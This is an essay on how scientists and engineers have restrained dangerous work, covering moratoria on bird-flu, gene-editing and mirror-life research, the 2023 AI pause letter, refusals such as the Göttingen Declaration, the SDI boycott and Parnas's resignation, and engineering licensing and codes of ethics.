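H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in nature. Critics feared that someone would use the results to start a pandemic, or that the virus would escape.

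In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat them. The journals were willing to consider this if the government could get those details to researchers who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for this. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full. The American advisers then looked at revised manuscripts and changed their minds, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

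On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily. The pause lasted just over a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had decided on safety rules, but researchers with American funding had to wait for new rules from Washington.

This pause had most of the advantages of the one in 1974. Very few laboratories did such work, the NIH had funded both groups, and the signatories were the people who had to stop. It overran because its end depended on governments, which needed far longer than 60 days to write their rules. The researchers could wait partly because they had already finished the experiments that caused the dispute.

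The pause also did not settle whether anyone should do such research. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the halt in December 2017. A funder can stop work that scientists would have continued, but only if they depend on its money.

### Gene-edited babies and the word "moratorium"

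By 2015 a method called CRISPR had made it fairly easy to cut DNA at a chosen place. Editing an adult's blood cells affects only that person, but edits to an embryo are heritable, meaning they can pass to later generations.

Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, were among 18 scientists, lawyers and ethicists who in March 2015 strongly discouraged attempts to create gene-edited children. *Trust in Science* compares the sequence of events with that of the 1970s, when informal talks were also followed by a published appeal and then a larger conference. The organisers of the 2015 conference, held in Washington that December, declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until it was safe and there was broad social agreement on the proposed use. They supported laboratory research in the meantime.

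The 2015 statement set conditions for projects but named nobody to decide whether a project had met them, whereas the 1974 letter had listed the experiments to pause. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, cited that report in support of his own project. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits had not worked as planned, and there were safer ways to protect the children from infection.

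Several American scientists had known something of He's plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none raised a public alarm. An informal norm works poorly if people who learn of a violation have nowhere obvious to report it. Chinese authorities acted only after the births, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a formal moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. They suggested that countries commit to allowing none for perhaps five years. A country could then go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its society agreed. Berg signed, along with the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Jennifer Doudna, who had developed the technique with Charpentier, did not sign. She preferred strict regulation and thought scientists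 had in effect been observing a moratorium already. Baltimore thought a formal halt would be too rigid.

Both sides opposed making edited babies at that point, and they disagreed mainly about whether a deadline and a formal promise would help. He Jiankui's case partly supports the advocates of a formal promise, because he had exploited a vague standard. But he had also evaded his own country's rules, so a more formal declaration would not have stopped him unless it gave someone the power to investigate him.

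In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on embryo editing, and later that year American start-ups announced plans to develop it. The University of the Witwatersrand reported in November 2026 that South Africans had held a national dialogue on whether to allow it, and for what purposes. Clinics stand to make a lot of money from safe embryo editing, and they could open in any country that allowed it.

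### Stopping before anyone can start

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Mirror bacteria do not exist, but chemists can already make some of their components.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror version. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The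 group thought that building one was at least ten years away, and asked funders not to support the attempt.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who joined the warning, had worked towards a mirror cell herself and given it up. Like Boyer and Cohen in 1974, she was asking others to forgo research she had already given up. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* reports that at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 she contrasted the original concern, combining properties of different organisms, with engineering something that does not exist in nature. Scientists held further meetings on mirror life in Paris that June and in Manchester in September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating it.

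The main dispute is over how early to stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell was a distant prospect and that broad restrictions would hold back useful chemistry. Mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body because our enzymes do not easily break them down. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It would make such drugs much easier to produce but would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror cell.

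Researchers give up little by halting early, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no laboratory is close to making them. It is also hard to tell whether the pledge works, because if nobody builds a mirror cell in the next few years, the reason may be that the task was too difficult.

### The six-month pause that AI developers ignored

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if developers did not agree quickly. It cited human germline modification and experiments that make viruses more dangerous as work that society had already halted.

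More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. A few DeepMind employees signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Large AI models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did those who asked do the work themselves? | Several leaders of the field did | Yes, including both main groups | Very few did |
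| Main source of money | NIH | Public funders, especially the NIH | Companies and private investors |
| What was off limits | Two described types of experiment | Work that might make H5N1 spread more easily | Training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| When it would end | After a meeting early in 1975 | After 60 days | After six months or more |
| Result | Seven-month halt | One-year halt | No halt |

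No major developer paused. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but did not present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk launched an AI company in July.

No company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 in those six months, so to an outsider, ordinary development looked much like a pause. A company could train a model in a private data centre and use it before telling anyone, whereas biologists had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it. And because OpenAI had kept the details of GPT-4 secret, a rival could not easily tell whether a planned model would be stronger. A limit on computing power would have been easier to check.

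The letter's circumstances resembled those of 1974 in one respect, since only a handful of companies could train such models. But those companies were competing for an enormous market, and Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI that January. No public agency could cut off their funding. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind with no assurance that the others would follow, and AI staff were still debating in 2026 whether a company should do so.

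Six months was also too short for the signatories' goal. They asked developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make advanced systems safe beyond reasonable doubt. The biologists at Asilomar had a promising safety measure within days because they knew how to weaken a bacterium. AI researchers had no comparable way to make a powerful model harmless, so the companies could see that a pause tied to that goal might last for years.

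Two years earlier, in *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) had drawn a different lesson from Asilomar, that AI experts would have more influence if those worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones agreed on practical steps. The 2023 letter instead divided the two groups, and several prominent researchers on present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticised it for focusing on hypothetical future systems. More unity might have helped with legislators, but it would not have changed the companies' incentives. Asilomar had its own bitter disagreements, but its dissenters mostly depended on the NIH for grants.

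The letter may have had more effect on politics than on training. Within two months US senators were questioning Altman about regulation, and in November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT already had about 100 million users when the letter appeared, so politicians would probably have taken up the subject anyway.

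## Refusing to do the work

Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter did not build large AI models, and the companies that did ignored it. People who do the work can refuse to continue. Their refusal is most likely to hurt a project if their skill is scarce and replacements take years to train. It also helps if so many people refuse that posts stay empty, or if those who refuse are so eminent that outsiders start to doubt the project. They also have to refuse in public, because if they leave quietly, their employer can replace them without explaining why they left.

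Scientists refused to work on nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1957, on military research at American universities in 1969, and on missile defence from 1985. No project stopped for lack of staff in any of these cases. The refusers had more success changing what other people thought of the work.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil. That promise did not rule out having them, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted his new army to have tactical ones, meant for use on a battlefield. Several nuclear physicists privately told the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, that they objected. According to the University of Göttingen, they considered their private objections a failure when Adenauer publicly played down the weapons on 5 April 1957, comparing them to a further development of artillery.

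A week later 18 scientists published a reply, the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), written mainly by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The signatories included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's wartime uranium project. They answered Adenauer that each tactical bomb or shell would have an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and they urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. They also declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, though they would continue to work on peaceful atomic energy.

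Adenauer had not asked the Göttingen physicists to build anything. He wanted American weapons, which American scientists had already designed. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) described the physicists' refusal as a hint that they would not cooperate with a German bomb project, but no such project existed. They were eminent, they refused publicly, and the country had few other senior nuclear physicists, but they had no weapons work to withhold.

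On 17 April five of the signatories met Adenauer, Strauss and two generals in Bonn. The government then repeated its 1954 promise not to produce nuclear weapons, and so had no reason to ask the scientists for help. Adenauer's party won an outright majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to give the army modern weapons, including ones that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States supplied the warheads and kept control of them.

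Alliance politics explains this outcome much better than the refusal does. Strauss was also negotiating secretly with France and Italy to produce nuclear weapons together, outside German territory. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks after he came to power in 1958. If he had let them continue, French laboratories might have done the work that the German physicists refused to do.

The declaration may still have made a purely German bomb harder to consider, and it gave opponents of nuclear arms a respected source to cite in the mass protests of 1958. It probably also helped the physicists, who wanted support for reactor research and so had a professional reason to separate that research from bombs in the public's mind. In a dissertation on the group, Lorenz finds that they acted together for different reasons and discusses the declaration as a public relations measure.

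### A day without research at MIT

By the late 1960s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was among the largest military contractors in the United States. Two of its laboratories did most of the military work. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, and Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly for the Air Force.

In December 1968, 50 senior MIT professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement calling the misuse of science "a major threat to the existence of mankind" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Founding Document*, 1968). Students had wanted a research strike. According to Inside Higher Ed, the professors disliked the word "strike" because it sounded confrontational. They settled on a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969. The students and professors organised separately,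 and the professors called their group the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS).

More than a dozen other universities held events that day. Physics Today (1969) reported that a physicist who opposed the stoppage organised a 16-hour "work-in" at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. One day is about 0.4 per cent of a working year, so nobody expected the stoppage to delay a weapon. MIT's administration endorsed it as a day of reflection, and a review on Bunk of the published speeches says this weakened any threat the stoppage posed.

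Protests against the Instrumentation Laboratory continued, mostly led by students. In October 1969 its founder, Charles Stark Draper, left as director after MIT adopted a new policy on war research that he had opposed (The Harvard Crimson, *M.I.T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). MIT hoped to move the laboratory towards civilian projects but found few sponsors for them. In 1970 it announced that it would give up the laboratory, which became an independent non-profit company in 1973 and continued to design guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles. Lincoln Laboratory stayed with MIT.

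Most of the professors and students who stopped work on 4 March did not design missile guidance, and the engineers who did kept their jobs. MIT's separation from the engineers' laboratory freed the university from association with the weapons, but also ended whatever influence the university had over them. Stanford responded to its own protests similarly, by separating from the Stanford Research Institute, which did military work.

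UCS outlasted the dispute and went on to question the safety of nuclear reactors. In the 1980s it campaigned against the missile defence programme that thousands of scientists refused to work on.

### The boycott of Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon got the nickname Star Wars. Its planners considered using lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them in space, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

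In spring 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university researchers and called their response overwhelming. That May, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign to persuade colleagues not to take the money. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two campaigns merged. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society quotes, signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and warned that prestigious universities would lend the programme legitimacy just when it was seeking more money from Congress. The organisers said they aimed to persuade the public and Congress, which did not require leaving the SDI office short of researchers.

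The organisers recruited one department at a time. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that more than 40 campuses had a pledge, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

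Signing a pledge could cost a scientist research funding. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said military research was "where the money is these days". Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators he didn't much want to fund people who loudly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Still, a professor who turned down one source of money kept a salary and could apply elsewhere. Staff at government and industrial laboratories seldom chose who paid for their work, so for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign. Their organisers wrote a letter to Congress instead, as Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained.

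The same article reported a survey that UCS had commissioned of 549 physicists, chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership:

| Stage of SDI | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

Most physicists opposed the finished system but supported the kind of research that the pledge asked them to refuse. Some may have thought the research harmless but signed to protest against its purpose. Others may have signed because their colleagues had. Jack Ruina, who had argued against missile defences at the 1964 Pugwash conference and was deeply concerned about SDI, worried about this pressure. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to turn down the money. Some of the programme's opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the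 campus, but they dropped the idea.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technical expertise, argues in *Discursive Choices* that the boycotters crossed the usual line between science and politics while presenting themselves in ways that suited existing institutions. For example, deciding which grants to apply for was an ordinary part of a professor's job, but thousands of professors used the pledge to announce the same decision together, which made it a political statement.

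The American Mathematical Society later took a similar position. About 7,000 members voted on a set of resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout for its elections. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57 per cent backed a resolution that the society would give SDI no support and its representatives would not seek SDI money. Individual members could still apply for SDI money.

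### What happened to recruitment and funding

Many researchers did apply for SDI funding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, a spokesman for the SDI office said that in early 1986 researchers had sent it 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research, and that it had money for only one in ten. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

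The office had an interest in looking popular, and it counted proposals of any quality. But even if only a third were any good, it had about 1,000 good ones to choose from and money for 300. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, also said that most signatories worked in fields the programme did not need. He was not neutral, but his claim fits what happened at Cornell, where between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty expressed interest in SDI contracts while physicists were organising the boycott. Most of the programme was not basic research anyway, so the universities could not have held it up for long.

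Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* gave the proposed SDI budget as $26 billion over five years, but Congress provided roughly $15 billion. Annual spending still more than doubled in that time. The boycott may have contributed to the shortfall by giving sceptical legislators evidence that leading physicists thought the plan was foolish. Legislators were also worried about a large budget deficit, and Democrats, who were more hostile to SDI, won control of the Senate in 1986.

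Another group of physicists may have hurt the SDI programme more by cooperating with it. The SDI office gave a panel of the American Physical Society access to secret information on lasers and particle beams. In April 1987 the panel reported that scientists would need ten or more years of research just to find out whether such weapons could work. The panel included researchers with military ties, so the programme's supporters could not easily dismiss the report as a protest.

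The United States never built the system Reagan had described. The Cold War ended first, and in 1993 the government turned to more limited defences.

### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas was one of nine computer scientists advising the SDI office, at $1,000 a day, on the software for running a battle. He had worked on software for military aircraft and did not object to defence research in general. On 28 June 1985 he resigned, sending the office eight short essays arguing that the software could never be trusted. He was the first scientist hired by the office known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

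Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. Adding slightly more weight to a bridge makes it bend slightly more, so engineers can test it under a few loads and use mathematics to predict how it will behave under others. But changing one character in a program can make it do something completely different. Engineers can test every possible state of a simple digital device, but a large program has too many. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

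Programmers normally find errors by using a program under realistic conditions, then fix them. Parnas described notes from such repairs on the walls of trucks that had carried military computers in Vietnam. Nobody could test missile defence software against a realistic nuclear attack, and a war would be over before anyone could repair the code. The designers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack.

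He argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the software beforehand, not that it was certain to fail. His argument was enough to undermine Reagan's plan, because a country that does not trust its defence will keep its nuclear missiles, and so will its rival.

Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who stayed on the panel, thought trustworthy software was possible. The panel finished its work without Parnas and reported that the task was feasible if designers divided the system into parts that could operate with little central coordination. Much of the disagreement was about whether those parts would fail independently. If three layers of defence each miss 10 per cent of warheads and their failures are independent, one warhead in 1,000 gets through. But a decoy that fools one layer may fool the others, and then the extra layers add much less protection. Parnas thought nobody could assume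 independence when an enemy was choosing the method of attack.

His argument was stronger for Reagan's original goal, because protecting cities almost perfectly left very little room for error. A partial defence of missile silos would still be useful if some warheads got through, so Seitz's approach made more sense there.

Parnas testified before Congress that December. In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton finds that physicists reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws, while computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice. Legislators could therefore find credentialed experts on either side of the software question. But the debate did at least cover software. In *Arguments that Count*, Slayton describes how the scientists who advised the government on earlier missile defences had no established way to analyse software's risks and concentrated on radars and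 missiles.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) circulated Parnas's essays, although he did not share all its objections to military computing. The group had grown out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started in 1981. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces CPSR's first decade. Its founders copied the chapter structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that opposed nuclear weapons. They debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work, and mostly chose the technical argument.

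CPSR was a campaigning federation and could not find its members other work or protect them from an employer. Many didn't need protection. Xerox's managers did not support the activism, but they didn't threaten anyone over it. In Boston a separate group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, helped people find jobs outside the defence industry. This made it easier to refuse defence work, which a public statement could not do.

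CPSR had less success against the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme of the same period that funded research on artificial intelligence. CPSR's leaders warned that AI systems could behave badly in situations nobody had foreseen, but the programme had broad support among computer scientists, including some at Xerox. Unlike SDI, it came from an agency that had funded their field for years, and it offered to pay for research that many of them already wanted to do.

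CPSR reached 3,100 members at the end of the 1980s but fell to 1,800 by 1995. The Cold War had ended, and early funding from foundations had run out. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. The money probably saved the group from collapse, but it also moved the group further from its original purpose. CPSR later dissolved.

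### Would someone else have done it anyway?

People who refuse dangerous work often hear that someone less scrupulous will take their place. That depends partly on how many others can do the job. If a funder has *r* suitable applicants for every grant, more than 1 − 1/*r* of them must refuse before any money goes unspent. With five applicants for every four grants (*r* = 1.25), that threshold is 20 per cent. With ten applicants for every grant, it is 90 per cent. The SDI office said it still had ten for every grant after thousands of scientists had signed the pledge.

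A conditional pledge would not have helped much. It reassures people who would refuse if others did, but the office could give its grants to people who had no wish to refuse. A professional body might try to force those people to refuse too, but it would risk breaking competition law. Google's staff had a similar problem with Project Maven in 2018, when another company was willing to take over the work.

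In these cases, the people who took the work that others refused do not seem to have been unusually reckless. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer for whom SDI was a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI was unreal but told him the program was good for their laboratories. Such people might refuse if they had other funding, but an appeal to conscience alone is less likely to persuade them.

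Refusal can also take the people most likely to object out of a project. The SDI panel lost its strongest sceptic when Parnas left, and it then endorsed the software's feasibility. If he had stayed, he might have persuaded it to add some warnings, but he would have had to argue in private with colleagues who were mostly committed to solving the problem and could have outvoted him. By leaving, he reached Congress and the newspapers, which listened partly because he had been on the panel. The office could not rebut the arguments in his essays by hiring another computer scientist.

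Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out and was surprised to keep them, but few junior engineers could count on the same outcome. He told the interviewer that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but that refusing all weapons work could sometimes "put the world in the hands of its worst enemies".

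## Licences, codes of ethics and support for members who object

David Parnas could leave the missile defence panel because he had a university post and a reputation. Most engineers who refuse an order have less security, and their employer can usually find someone else who will comply. Licensing can change this if only licensed people may do the work and they can lose their licences for approving something unsafe. Any replacement would then also risk their licence by approving unsafe work.

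American states have licensed engineers since 1907, but most American engineers work without a licence. Many belong to societies with codes of ethics, which do not need a legislature's approval. A few societies have defended members whose employers punished them for putting safety first.

### From degree to seal

Every American state licenses engineers through a board. An applicant normally needs a degree from an accredited programme (one whose curriculum an outside body has approved) and must pass an examination in engineering fundamentals. After at least four years of practical work, usually under a licensed engineer, the applicant takes a second examination in one discipline (Slippery Rock University, *Engineer Licensing Requirements by State*).

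Those who pass become professional engineers, or PEs, and get a personal seal to stamp on drawings. Only a PE may seal plans and submit them to a public authority for approval, according to *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018), by a task force of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). If a developer wants thinner columns than the engineer thinks safe, the engineer can refuse to seal the drawings, and the city will not issue a permit.

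State rules also oblige PEs to put public safety first, and set out how to discipline those who don't, as *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* notes. The Texas board can reprimand or fine engineers, suspend or revoke their licences, and act at once if the public is in imminent danger. It must protect the identity of anyone who complains anonymously, which makes it safer to report a colleague or an employer.

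The seal also determines who is responsible for a mistake. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the same long rods. The builders used pairs of shorter rods instead, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints. The lead engineer had approved the change without making sure it was safe. He later argued that each engineer on a project was responsible only for his own part. Sharma recounts in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever seals a design is responsible for all of it. Missouri's board took away two engineers' licences, but only after the deaths. Boards don't check each design, so they prevent accidents mainly by making engineers afraid of losing their licences.

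### The New London school explosion

On 18 March 1937 a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, killing almost 300 people. To save money, the school had tapped a local company's waste gas line, and a faulty pipe connection let gas collect under the building, where nobody could smell it (NOAA, 2015). Two bus drivers, a janitor and a welder had made the connection, according to Practical Engineering.

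Ten weeks later, on 28 May, the governor signed an emergency licensing law. According to the text reproduced in *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), legislators were responding to complaints that the public could not tell who was qualified. The law allowed only people with a licence to practise engineering or call themselves engineers, and the governor appointed six engineers to the board.

The explosion probably brought the law forward by a few years at most. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) counts 40 states that already licensed some or all engineers by then, and the last state passed its law in 1947. Wyoming had started licensing engineers in 1907 because people with no engineering background were filing poor maps and plans with their permit applications. Disasters mainly helped states agree on a law sooner. California acted quickly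 after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed some 400 people, whereas other states could take more than four years to agree.

Licensing probably would not have saved the school either. A law about engineers does not stop a janitor from connecting a pipe unless another rule requires an engineer to approve the work. Texas also required gas companies to add a strong-smelling compound to natural gas, which dealt with the danger directly. The licence was easier to get than its origins suggest. Applicants did not have to pass an examination until 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

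### The industrial exemption

In 1965 the Texas legislature exempted employees of private companies from the engineering licensing law, mainly because industry thought the law was too restrictive. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* says that 53 states and territories now have some form of this provision, called the industrial exemption. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* traces these exemptions to a campaign that companies began around 1940.

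An engineer who designs a bridge for a city therefore needs a licence, while one who designs brakes for a car manufacturer generally does not. NSPE's task force estimated that only 15 to 20 per cent of engineering graduates ever get a licence, and partly blamed the exemption.

Defenders of the exemption say a company should bear the liability for a mass-produced product, since no employee could pay for the damage it might do. Mechanical engineers, many of whom work in manufacturing, have also worried about having to satisfy a different board in each state. Their society, ASME (2014), supported the exemption but said it would reconsider if boards recognised one another's licences more readily.

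NSPE wants states to abolish the licensing exemption. Its *Licensure Exemptions* argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. The task force proposed that companies remain financially liable for their managers' instructions while a PE controls the design. This would deal with the liability problem, but companies have reason to resist it because it would also let an employee block a profitable product. The exemption removes the engineer's veto where it might be most useful, in firms that control both the product and the engineer's job. Nearly everyone who builds advanced AI works for such a firm.

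### Better work or higher prices?

Many economists think licensing mainly protects people who already have licences. Fewer people can offer the service, so prices rise, and customers may get no better work. In a 2015 White House review of research on a range of occupations, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12.

Some licensed occupations were never very dangerous. Sharma calls the case for licensing hair braiders dubious at best, and quotes a finding that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But there is some evidence that licensing helps where mistakes can kill. The economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing American midwives between 1900 and 1940 reduced deaths among mothers by several per cent. Safer ways of delivering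 babies already existed, and a board could check whether a midwife knew them.

Engineering is harder to study because serious failures are rare. Suppose that one unlicensed project in 10,000 fails badly and that licensing halves the rate. A researcher would need about 470,000 projects of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. So a lack of proof that engineering licences save lives is only weak evidence that they don't.

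### Does reading a code change decisions?

A professional society can adopt a code of ethics much more easily than a legislature can pass a licensing law. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing researchers and professionals. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers, each with at least five years' experience, to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

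Everyone then considered 11 situations, most based on dilemmas developers had posted online, and for each one either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11, for students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would write it, but 12 of the other 44 would. Stories about what happened to real people may work better than general principles, though students who follow the news might differ from their classmates in other ways.

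With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. And it tested whether a code changes someone's mind. A code may be more useful to an engineer who has already decided to refuse and wants something to show a manager. Even then, the ACM's code is weak support, because the worst the ACM can do is expel a member, and nobody needs to be a member to write software.

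### Licensing software engineers in Texas

In June 1998 the Texas board voted to license software engineers. Its representatives told an ACM panel that they wanted to assure public safety. The panel concluded that nobody knew how to design a test showing that those who passed would write safe programs. Programmers had nothing comparable to the building codes that structural engineers applied.

In May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, gives its reasons. The Texas licence covered only consultants, not the employees who wrote safety-critical software for companies, so it would do little for safety. Some council members also suspected that engineering boards wanted fees from a growing field. A minority of the panel wanted to help with licensing anyway because they thought it was inevitable, and some hoped it would make the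 field mature. The council feared that the ACM's help would lead people to think that licences guaranteed safety.

In June 2000 the ACM left a joint committee with the computing society of IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing software engineers. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM, 2002) points out that candidates for a licence would also have had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

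Very few people applied. Communications of the ACM's *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, written by a supporter who had advised the board, found 44 licensed software engineers four years after the vote. A rule that waived the examinations for people with at least 12 years' experience had helped them qualify. Two sceptical professors at Rice University reported that licensing had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it (Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*).

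A national examination in software engineering followed in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board, NSPE itself and two IEEE bodies among the examination's developers. It attracted 81 candidates in five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. Only 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES, the council that runs the examinations, reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

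Collins, an engineering dean, partly blames the general examination that candidates had to pass first, which covered subjects many competent software engineers had not studied. The exemption for employees probably mattered more, because it let most software engineers have the same career without a licence. Doctors and lawyers put up with long and partly irrelevant examinations because they can't practise otherwise.

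### Three engineers at BART

Engineers without a licence to protect them have sometimes turned to their societies. In 1971 Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder were working on BART, a new rail system for the San Francisco area with computer-controlled trains. They thought the contractor was not testing the control system properly. When their managers took no action, the engineers went privately to members of BART's board of directors, and the dispute reached the newspapers. The board sided with the managers, and in March 1972 BART dismissed all three engineers.

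In October, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, a faulty component made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train ran off the end of the track at Fremont and injured several people.

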